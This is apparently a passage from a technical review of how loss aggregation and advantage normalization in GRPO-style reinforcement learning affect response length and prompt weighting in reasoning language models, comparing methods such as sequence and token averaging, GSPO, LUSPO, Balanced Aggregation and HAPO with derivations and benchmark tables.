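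A negative value means that wrong answers are longer on average. In the four-response example, correct answers average 250 tokens, wrong ones average 750 and the overall average is 500, so the value is (250 − 750) / 500 = −1. Dividing by the overall average puts the gap in proportion, since 500 tokens is a large difference between responses of about 1,000 tokens but a small one between responses of about 10,000.

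On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, sequence averaging produced a large negative length bias, and the model scored lower than it did with most of the other methods tested. On the distilled model, sequence averaging trained stably and reached similar accuracy to token averaging.

Nohara and colleagues explain the contrast by how much response lengths vary at the start. They measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, over the first ten steps of training with token averaging:

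| Model | All responses | Responses to the same prompt | Average lengths of different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.53 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The middle column is the relevant one, because the division acts on responses that are compared within a group. At a value of 0.45, a response one standard deviation shorter than average has 2.6 times the token weight of a response one standard deviation longer. In the four-response example, the value is 0.84 and the token weights differ by a factor of twelve. Response lengths vary even more for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, at 1.10. The base model mixes short attempts with a few very long ones, and sequence averaging gives the tokens in the long ones very little weight. The distilled model's responses are all long, so the division changes little.

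High variation could have caused the base model's bad scores in two ways, which the experiment does not separate. Unequal weights make updates erratic, the effect that Nohara and colleagues stress, and they also weaken the penalty on long wrong answers. The two models differ in many other ways, including the maximum response length in training (8,000 tokens for one and 16,000 for the other), so the explanation rests on a plausible fit with two cases.

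Two other methods in the same study make the account more credible. DRPO, which rewards short correct responses, scores each response by its average log-probability per token and so contains the same division. It too left a large negative length bias on the base model and trained without trouble on the distilled one. GFPO, which is meant to curb length, samples a group of responses and trains only on the shortest. When Nohara and colleagues kept the shortest 8 of 16 responses, output on both models ended up longer than with no length control. They suspect that the filter removes long wrong answers before training can penalise them. If so, GFPO is an extreme form of sequence averaging. It gives tokens in the longest half of each group a weight of zero, whereas sequence averaging only reduces the weight of tokens in longer responses.

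*Part I* (2025), a study that tested common training tricks one by one, found a similar split in a larger model. The base version of Qwen3-8B learned faster and reached higher accuracy with token averaging than with sequence averaging. The aligned version, which had already been trained to follow instructions, did better with sequence averaging on most datasets. These results concern accuracy rather than length, but they make it less likely that the contrast between base and distilled models is a quirk of two small models.

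### When the same division shortens responses

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the balance between correct and wrong responses keeps the length bias modest in GRPO, but that this balance breaks down in GSPO. In GSPO, dividing by response length can make responses shrink to a fraction of their former length.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSPO, a method developed at Alibaba to stop training runs from breaking down. GRPO computes each importance ratio from a single sampled token. That is too little to correct anything, so the ratio mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In one such model with 48 layers, about 10% of the chosen sub-networks changed after every update, even for the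 same response.

GSPO replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response. The natural choice would be the product of all the token ratios, but that product swings wildly. If each token of a 1,000-token response becomes just 0.1% more likely, the product is about 2.7. GSPO therefore takes the $T_i$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/T_i}$$

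In the example, $s_i$ is 1.001. The program multiplies it by the response's advantage, clips it, and averages over the group. Since $s_i$ stays close to 1, the clipping band has to be very narrow. Zheng and colleagues used a band from 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for their GRPO baseline.

Clipping now acts on whole responses. If the 1,000-token response is correct, all its tokens drop out of the update because its ratio of 1.001 is above the upper limit, whereas GRPO would have kept them all. A wrong response drops out when its ratio is below the lower limit. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet learned faster with the same amount of computation. They take this as a sign of how noisy the token ratios were.

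GSPO's objective contains no average over tokens, so it might seem free of length division. But the root brings the division back. The logarithm of $s_i$ is the average of the token log-ratios, and when the optimiser differentiates it, each response contributes

$$s_i\,\hat A_i\,\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

With $s_i$ near 1, this is the gradient of sequence averaging.

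The balance between right and wrong answers differs. Training raises the ratios of correct responses and lowers those of wrong ones, and developers often set the band wider above 1 than below it. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* used a band of 0.998 to 1.0025. More wrong responses than correct ones then reach their limit and drop out of the update. In the four-response example, losing both wrong answers would leave nothing to offset the push towards brevity from the two correct ones, because each token in the 100-token answer has four times the weight of a token in the 400-token answer.

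The proposed remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's clipped term by its length $T_i$. This cancels the $1/T_i$ in the gradient, and with $s_i$ near 1 every token has the same weight, as under constant division. Everything else in GSPO stays as it was. The training runs compared the two methods on an ordinary model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model that reads images:

| Model | Tests | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO |
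|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Four mathematics sets | 37.3% | 41.3% | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 68.0% | 80.0% | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Six sets with images | 43.6% | 45.6% | – | – |

The image model gives the clearest comparison of response lengths, because the developers also trained it with GRPO, changing only the loss function. Responses grew longer during training with GRPO and became much shorter with GSPO, while LUSPO's stayed long and stable. GRPO averaged 44.0% on the six tests, slightly above GSPO, and beat LUSPO on two of them.

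Removing the length division thus made responses longer here but shorter in the runs of Liu and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the direction depends on which responses supply the gradient. The division reduces the penalty on long wrong answers when wrong answers contribute fully to the gradient, but when clipping has removed many of them, its remaining effect is to favour short correct answers.

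That explanation may not be complete. Samineni and colleagues trained on correct responses alone, the most extreme case of the imbalance, and response lengths stayed roughly constant rather than collapsing, although the task and model were different. GSPO's collapse on the image model occurred with ViRL39K, a collection of questions about charts, diagrams and science. When the developers added mathematics problems that require longer reasoning, responses grew under GSPO too. LUSPO still scored higher with that mixture, 45.9% against 43.6%, so its advantage does not come only from preventing a collapse.

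LUSPO does not remove every effect of length either, because it keeps GSPO's ratio. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that the root in this ratio hides how far the model has moved on long responses. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, a 100-token response becomes 1.1 times as likely as before and a 1,000-token response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but both get a ratio of 1.001 and the same correction.

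### Other causes of long answers

Advice based on the length-bias claim has become standard. *What Broke & Why*, for example, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep growing while accuracy stays flat. But this pattern has other common causes, and changing the averaging rule will not fix all of them.

A learned reward model can give higher scores to longer text. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against such a model, and its answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Because longer answers earned higher rewards, even an unbiased gradient would push the model to write more. The paper fixed this by changing the reward. Rescaling rewards within each group raised the test score from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers of 1,178 tokens.

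This problem is largely absent when a program checks a final answer, but it can be mistaken for the effect of length division because both make responses longer under GRPO. In the reward-model case, training favours long responses, while length division helps long responses only among those that training discourages.

A response that hits the length limit before stating its answer usually scores 0, so the longest responses in a batch are wrong partly because the program cut them off. This widens the gap in length between wrong and right responses under any averaging rule. The limit also pushes length down, since shorter attempts are more likely to finish. The main experiments in *PAEC* (2026) had a limit of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of responses at the start of training, and the paper acknowledges that the limit may select against long responses. *An Imperfect Verifier is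 Good Enough* suggests the same reason for a steady fall in the median length of responses from Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Nohara and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing limits that fewer than 5% of responses exceeded at first.

Hard problems produce long wrong answers on their own. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models often write until they are close to the length limit when they cannot solve a prompt. Many training programs also skip prompts that the model always gets right, so the remaining prompts get harder as the model improves. One such scheme led to a sharp rise in response length late in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Under these schemes, a plot of average length over time reflects changes in the questions as well as in the model.

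Some growth in response length is useful. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues found that methods with longer output were generally more accurate, and that length penalties made the model worse. The distilled model did best at an intermediate length. Beyond that point, its most frequent answer to a question stayed as accurate or improved, but its answers varied more, so the average score fell. Token averaging and sequence averaging both left the distilled model in this overlong range, so dividing by response length cannot explain why they did worse than the runs with a moderate length penalty.

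Responses can also grow longer on easy questions, which neither hard problems nor length division readily explains. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tracked responses to a fixed set of easy questions during the training of Qwen3-4B-Base. The responses kept getting longer, while accuracy stayed about level. Most answers to easy questions are correct, and length division favours shorter answers among the correct ones, so it would not be expected to cause this growth. The model probably carries over habits it learns on hard questions, such as checking a step twice.

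In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, responses under plain GRPO shrank almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward for a correct answer about a recording without writing out any reasoning. With the paper's richer reward but no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. With the penalty, their length stayed within a narrow range.

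## Is it neutral to count every token equally?

Token averaging gives every token equal weight, so wrong answers take up more of the update than right ones when they are longer. *DAPO*, which made the best-known case for token averaging in March 2025, focused on a different problem, that sequence averaging gives too little weight to the tokens in long responses.

### The case for token averaging

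The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with a limit of 20,480 tokens per response. They argue that with sequence averaging, the model learns too little from good solutions of such lengths and is penalized too lightly for gibberish. They wanted any pattern that affects the reward to be encouraged or discouraged equally, regardless of the response's length. Token averaging does this for responses with the same advantage.

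Their evidence comes partly from two training curves, one for response length and one for entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At very low entropy, the model writes nearly the same response every time and stops exploring, while the team associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition. Under sequence averaging, both curves rose in a way the team calls unhealthy. Length still grew with token averaging, but "more healthily". They give no threshold for what is healthy, and in practice they judge a run by its length and validation accuracy together.

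The effect on accuracy was small. The team added their changes to GRPO one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Setup | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual penalty near the length limit | 41% |
| + token averaging | 42% |
| + filtering of prompts | 50% |

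AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one percentage point is about a third of a problem. The team acknowledges that token averaging added less than the other steps and says that its main benefit was more stable training. Token averaging might have added more if it had come earlier, because two of the changes before it already deal with overlong responses and left it less to fix.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, instead started with a complete system of seven changes and removed them one at a time. Without token averaging, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 60% to 53%. Three runs of the full system peaked at 60% to 61%, so the drop is larger than the variation between runs. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model, but their method uses a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token, so the result may not carry over to GRPO.

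A third estimate comes from *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for verl, the open-source training program on which *DAPO* runs. It lists reproduction runs that reached 44% without token averaging or prompt filtering, 50% with token averaging added, and 52% with both. A six-point gain is much larger than a one-point gain, but the 44% run used different graphics processors and a different software image. According to the same page, this kind of training is still fragile, and even a setting for faster execution may reduce accuracy. The page also says that most of the original experiments, including the best one, did not ignore cut-off responses, although that is the first step in the table, so the steps may not be strictly cumulative.

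These estimates of one, six and seven points come from overlapping teams working with one base model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), from a separate team, found that token averaging consistently led to longer responses than GRPO, but not necessarily more accurate ones. The paper suggests that token averaging gives the model feedback at each step, which encourages it to keep writing. That explanation does not fit the formula, because every token in a response still has the same advantage. A likelier reason is that sequence averaging favours short correct answers and token averaging does not.

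### How wrong answers come to outweigh correct ones

Huang and colleagues derive the imbalance between right and wrong answers for a checker that gives 1 or 0. Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are correct. With spread normalization, the advantages are

$$\hat A_{+}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad \hat A_{-}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

for correct and wrong responses. With one correct response in four, these are the familiar 1.73 and −0.58.

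Let $\delta_{i,t}$ be what is left of a token's term in the objective after taking out the advantage. Before the first update it equals 1, and its gradient is the gradient of the token's log-probability. Token averaging over a group of $N$ tokens then gives

$$\mathcal J_{\text{group}}=\frac1N\Big(\hat A_{+}\sum_{\text{correct}}\delta_{i,t}+\hat A_{-}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\delta_{i,t}\Big)$$

If the correct responses have an average length of $\bar T_{+}$, they contain $k\bar T_{+}$ tokens, and the first sum equals $k\bar T_{+}\bar\delta_{+}$, where $\bar\delta_{+}$ is the average of $\delta$ over those tokens. The second sum equals $(G-k)\bar T_{-}\bar\delta_{-}$ in the same way. Multiplying the number of responses by the size of the advantage gives $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ on both sides, so

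$$\mathcal J_{\text{group}}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\Big(\bar T_{+}\,\bar\delta_{+}-\bar T_{-}\,\bar\delta_{-}\Big)$$

The success rate affects both terms equally, so only the average lengths make their weights differ. In the four-response example, the averages are 250 and 750 tokens, and the expression becomes $0.25\,\bar\delta_{+}-0.75\,\bar\delta_{-}$. The push away from wrong answers has three times the weight of the push towards correct ones. Under sequence averaging, the weights don't depend on length, and both are 0.5.

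In mathematics, wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones, so in practice token averaging tilts the update towards penalising wrong answers rather than reinforcing correct ones. The tilt would reverse if correct answers were longer. The direction matters because a penalty makes what the model wrote less likely without indicating what it should have written.

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, had already objected to token averaging with a simpler example. One response has an advantage of 1 and 500 tokens, and another has an advantage of 0.5 and 1,500 tokens. Token averaging gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so they contribute 0.25 and 0.375 to the total, and the response with half the advantage has more influence. Both advantages are positive, so length can also distort comparisons between good answers. But this example needs graded rewards, because a right-or-wrong checker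 gives all the correct answers in a group the same advantage.

Yang and colleagues average the loss over the tokens within each response, then add up these averages without dividing by the number of responses. Every group has the same number of responses, so their rule is sequence averaging multiplied by a constant. They argue that dividing weakens the advantages.

### Three remedies that amount to the same update

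Huang and colleagues propose a rule called Balanced Aggregation. It averages over the tokens of the correct responses and the tokens of the wrong responses separately, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses on each side:

$$L_{\text{bal}}=\frac kG\cdot\frac1{N_{+}}\sum_{\text{correct}}\ell_{i,t}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac1{N_{-}}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\ell_{i,t}$$

Here $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of tokens in the correct and wrong responses. In the example, $N_{+}$ is 500 and $N_{-}$ is 1,500, and each side gets a share of one half. The 100-token answer therefore has a weight of 0.5 × 100/500, or 0.1.

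| Response | Response weight, sequence averaging | Response weight, token averaging | Response weight, Balanced Aggregation | Token weight, Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00033 |
| Wrong, 1,200 tokens | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00033 |

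The rule achieves part of what *DAPO* aimed for. A pointless repetition now gets the same penalty per token in both wrong answers, so a model cannot dilute the penalty by writing more. But the penalty is 0.00033 per token, compared with 0.0005 under token averaging, and a token in a correct answer counts three times as much as one in a wrong answer. Unless correct and wrong answers have the same average length, no rule can treat all tokens equally and also balance the two sides without changing the advantages.

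The shares follow the number of responses, instead of being one half each, because the advantages already compensate for how rare each verdict is. If one response in four is correct, multiplying shares of 1/4 and 3/4 by advantages of size 1.73 and 0.58 gives about 0.43 on both sides. Equal shares would give 0.87 and 0.29, which would tilt the update towards encouragement. For graded rewards, Huang and colleagues use the sum of the advantages on each side instead of the number of responses.

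Another approach is to keep the token weights equal and change the advantages. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this as part of a larger method, HAPO. Each token inherits the reward of its response, and HAPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation over all the tokens in the group, instead of over the responses. In the example, a quarter of the tokens belong to correct answers, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantages change from +1 and −1 to +1.73 and −0.58. Multiplied by the token-averaging weights of 0.25 and 0.75, they become +0.43 and −0.43, equal in size and opposite in sign.

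Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, arrived at nearly the same formula from a different question. They asked which baseline makes the gradient least noisy. The exact answer is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient, which is too expensive to compute. If the gradients of different tokens are similar in size and roughly at right angles to each other, however, the squared size is proportional to the response's length. The baseline then becomes

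$$b^{*}=\frac{\sum_i T_i\,r_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

HAPO subtracts this token-level mean. In the example, the mean is 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. Hao and colleagues sum each response's token terms without dividing by its length, and they do not divide by the standard deviation.

For a single prompt, these three methods produce the same update apart from its size. In each, the multiplier is proportional to $1/N_{+}$ for a correct token and $1/N_{-}$ for a wrong token, so the four responses in the example influence the update in the ratio 1:4:1:4. The methods differ in the overall factor for each group, which affects how much one prompt counts relative to another.

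Under constant division, this imbalance is mainly a source of noise, not a bias like the one that comes from dividing each response by its own length. Moving the baseline from 0.5 to 0.25 turns a three-to-one tilt towards punishment into an even split, but the model still moves in the same average direction because a baseline adds nothing on average. If noise grows with length as He and colleagues estimate, the noise in the example is proportional to $\sum_i T_i(r_i-b)^2$, which falls by a quarter, from 500 to 375.

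The average gradient stays the same only approximately, however, because a long response counts for more in its own baseline. Clipping can also make an imbalance do more harm than adding noise, because it treats updates that raise a token's probability differently from those that lower it. In their HAPO experiments, Liu and colleagues combined token averaging with a looser lower clipping limit for tokens the model was uncertain about. Wrong answers dominated the gradient, the probabilities of those tokens fell quickly, and both entropy and response length dropped. The *DAPO* team had blamed sequence averaging for the opposite problem, rising entropy and response length.

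Correcting the imbalance brings modest gains in both papers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mid-sized mathematics model, HAPO's token-level centring alone raised average accuracy on six mathematics sets from 46.97% to 48.56%. When Liu and colleagues added it to two of HAPO's other components, accuracy rose from 48.74% to 49.42%. Hao and colleagues compared their baseline with GRPO on a model that had already learned from long worked solutions. Accuracy with their baseline was higher on AIME 2024 (68.50% against 67.96%) and MATH-500 (95.26% against 95.10%), but lower on AIME 2025 (50.00% against 50.21%). Their comparison also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so even these small differences may not come from the baseline.

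### What happened in training

Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which only the averaging rule changed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with *DAPO*'s other settings, once on about 17,000 problems from the *DAPO* project and once on about 53,000 problems from a collection called Polaris. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 128 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. They then tested the models on five mathematics sets and one programming set, with eight responses to each question. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets, first at the best point of the run and then at the last step:

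| Model and training problems | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *DAPO* | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, *DAPO* | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

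The three rules have nearly the same peak scores, averaging 41.9%, 42.1% and 42.2% over the four rows. Balanced Aggregation has the highest peak in only two rows, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Polaris it is more than a point behind token averaging. Peak scores also overstate performance, because picking the best checkpoint favours runs that fluctuate.

The rules differ more at the last step, where the averages are 39.3% for sequence averaging, 38.4% for token averaging and 40.2% for Balanced Aggregation. Token averaging loses 3.7 points on average between its peak and the end of training, compared with 2.6 for sequence averaging and 2.0 for Balanced Aggregation. This larger drop goes against the *DAPO* team's main reason for preferring token averaging, its stability, but fits the noise estimates of He and colleagues, which also favour sequence averaging.

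Balanced Aggregation leads at the last step in three of the four rows. Its lead is 2.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B with the *DAPO* problems, but only about 0.3 points in the other two rows, which is hard to tell from chance with one figure for each combination. Huang and colleagues also report how often at least one of the eight responses was correct. By that measure, Balanced Aggregation finished last on Qwen3-1.7B with Polaris, at 55.5% against 57.3% for sequence averaging. The case for the rule depends on its smaller decline late in training, which appears mostly on one of the two models.

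On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the training loss stayed close to zero under sequence averaging and Balanced Aggregation, but under token averaging it drifted and settled well above zero. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that long wrong answers skew the gradient. The formula does predict the drift. Before the first update every $\delta$ equals 1, so in the four-response example the loss is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 under token averaging and exactly zero under the other two rules. But this also means that the loss mostly reflects the length gap, and would be above zero whenever wrong answers were longer, whether or not the model learned badly. The curve therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that token averaging harms learning.

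Huang and colleagues also found that the ranking of the two older rules depends on the model. They describe token averaging as better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sequence averaging as better on Qwen3-1.7B. Their results support this in six of eight comparisons. In the other two, sequence averaging is ahead at the last step on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the *DAPO* problems, and token averaging is ahead at the peak on Qwen3-1.7B with Polaris.

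Their explanation is that sequence averaging works less well when response lengths vary a lot, and token averaging works less well when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. The response lengths they tracked during training fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, and the length gap between its wrong and correct answers was generally smaller, while Qwen3-1.7B's gap was consistently larger.

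The first half of the explanation agrees with the contrast Nohara and colleagues found between a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and a distilled one. The similarly named model here appears to be the version that Qwen's developers had already trained to reason, which would explain why its response lengths varied less and why sequence averaging suited it.

The second half has less support, because the two models also had different length limits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could write at most 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B at most 8,192. A low limit cuts off long wrong answers, which keeps the length gap small regardless of the model. Training one model under both limits would show whether the ranking depends on the length gap or the model.

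## Which prompts count most?

An update divides its weight among prompts as well as among the responses to each one. GRPO sets part of each prompt's weight through spread normalization, before it averages any losses. With a right-or-wrong checker, the standard deviation of a group's rewards depends only on the share of correct responses, so dividing by it changes a prompt's weight according to its difficulty. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias and removed the division in Dr. GRPO for that reason.

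In a group of 16, the standard deviation is 0.5 when 8 responses are correct and 0.24 when only 1 is. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update that results. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, it is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\bar s_{+}$ and $\bar s_{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of correct and wrong responses. Without spread normalization, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$, which is 4.3 times as large for the evenly split group as for the group with one correct response (0.25 against 0.059). With normalization, the factor is $\sigma$, which is only 2.1 times as large (0.5 against 0.24). Evenly split prompts have the largest updates either way, but normalization reduces the difference between them and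 very hard prompts. It does the same for very easy prompts, because 15 correct responses out of 16 give the same $\sigma$ as one.

### What the weights maximise

Changing the weights of prompts changes what training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that with rewards of 0 or 1, several common algorithms climb the average of a transformed success rate:

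$$J_h(\theta)=\mathbb E_q\big[h(p_\theta(q))\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(q)$ is the success rate on prompt $q$, and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on how the algorithm computes advantages.

The proof looks at one response in a group and counts how many of the other $G-1$ are correct. Call this count $s$. The response's advantage is then some number $u_s$ if it is correct and another number $v_s$ if it is wrong. The responses are independent, so one can hold $s$ fixed and average over everything that this response might have been:

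$$\mathbb E\big[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\big|\,s\big]=u_s\sum_{\text{correct}}\nabla\pi_\theta(o\mid q)+v_s\sum_{\text{wrong}}\nabla\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=(u_s-v_s)\,\nabla p$$

The last step works because the probabilities of all correct responses add up to $p$ and those of all wrong responses to $1-p$, so the two sums are $\nabla p$ and $-\nabla p$. It remains to average over $s$, which follows a binomial distribution:

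$$\kappa(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad \kappa(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(u_s-v_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

The multiplier $\kappa$ depends only on the success rate $p$, so if $h$ is a function whose derivative is $\kappa$, the chain rule gives $\kappa(p)\nabla p = \nabla h(p)$, which completes the proof.

Plain REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, uses the reward as the advantage, so $u_s-v_s=1$ and $h$ is the identity. Rejection sampling averages the gradient over only the correct responses, which gives a transform close to $\log p$. For GRPO with very large groups, the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the transform is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derived the same function for GRPO in the same month.

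The table shows the multiplier at four success rates. The rows for groups of 16 come from substituting each algorithm's advantages into the formula for $\kappa$.

| Algorithm | Transform | Multiplier | $p$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.1 | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
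| GRPO, groups of 16 | – | – | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Rejection sampling, groups of 16 | – | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 15 | 8.1 | 2 | 1.1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because adjusting the learning rate can offset any difference in overall size. With very large groups, a small gain in success on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time counts 5 times as much under GRPO as the same gain on a prompt it solves 50% of the time, and 50 times as much under the logarithm. GRPO is also the only one of the three that gives extra weight to prompts the model already solves most of the time.

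These results apply to the simple case of one update per set of responses, without clipping or division by length. Sequence averaging would introduce another weighting factor based on length. Programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves GRPO's transform closer to the identity.

### Groups without a signal

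The extra weight on very hard prompts is smaller in practice because most of their groups contain no correct answer. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that all 16 responses in a group are wrong is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Every advantage in such a group is zero, whatever the transform, so GRPO's multiplier at that success rate is 3.7 instead of 10. Even with the 64 responses per question in *DeepSeekMath*, about 53% of groups would give no signal.

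*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines the groups that remain. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time and a group of 16 contains a correct answer, the observed success rate is at least 6%, so the prompt looks easier than it is. A lone correct response then gets an advantage of 3.9 instead of the 9.9 it would get using the true success rate. On very easy prompts, by contrast, correct responses get advantages that are too large.

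Bay and Yearick calculated how many responses a prompt needs before its average update reaches 95% of the large-group value. A prompt with a success rate of 50% needs 11, and one with a success rate of 5% needs 69. With groups of 8, the harder prompt gets only 54% of its large-group update.

They also applied the formulas to the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, using the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, over 64 attempts at each problem. With very large groups, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update without spread normalization and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of 8, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. At that group size, 44% of the problems would give no signal in a typical step. Larger groups would reduce that percentage only up to a point, because the model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its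 64 attempts and 7.2% in all of them.

### Do all the transforms lead to the same place?

Davis and Recht consider these differences unimportant. If a model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, every increasing transform has the same optimum, a 100% success rate on each prompt. They compare choosing a transform to choosing between hinge loss and logistic loss, two standard ways of penalising classification errors, which pick the same boundary when a straight line can separate the classes. They see no reason to prefer any transform to the identity, though they acknowledge that the choice may affect how training proceeds and that its effects are hard to predict when there are many prompts.

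The argument assumes that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real runs stop earlier, and the transform affects which prompts the model has learned by then. Suppose each prompt has its own single parameter, which a logistic function turns into a success rate, and groups are very large. All three methods would eventually solve every prompt, but under plain REINFORCE, a prompt that starts at 1% takes about 8 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. The ratio is 3.7 under GRPO's transform and 1.8 under the logarithm.

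Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts whose starting success rates came from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of prompts had reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may exist only because GRPO trains faster. It divides each update by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, which is never above 0.5, so every update is at least doubled unless the learning rate is lowered to match.

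A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can speed up or slow down learning on another. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on a hard problem together with an easy one. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed it down, and progress on the hard problem stalled while the model improved on the easy one. In that case, the relative weights of the two problems in the loss matter for as long as the stall lasts, which may be the whole run.

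The argument also assumes that the model has enough capacity. Suppose a model cannot tell two kinds of problem apart. Method A solves the 70% of prompts that are of one kind, method B solves the rest, and the model can only choose how often to use each method. Average success is highest if the model always uses A, which solves 70% of prompts every time and the others never. The average logarithm of success is highest if the model uses A 70% of the time. Average success then falls to 58%, but every prompt has at least a 30% chance of being solved on each attempt, and with eight attempts per prompt the model would solve about 98% of prompts at least once. The transforms no longer share an optimum, and which result is better depends on how many attempts the user can make.

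GRPO's transform gives the same result as the identity in this example. Its multiplier is the same at success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, or at any two rates that add up to 1, so the update always favours the larger group of prompts. Extra weight on hard prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps improving on them.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of conflict in real models. It studied training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. This objective gives each prompt a multiplier of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is largest for hard prompts. On any single prompt, an update that raises pass@k also raises the ordinary success rate. But across prompts, the weighted total can lower average success if improving the hard prompts makes the model worse at the others. When an 8-billion-parameter distilled model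 was tested on 550 problems from MATH, updates that helped with the hard problems tended to reduce average success, and the pass@k weights were enough to make the combined update point towards lower average success.

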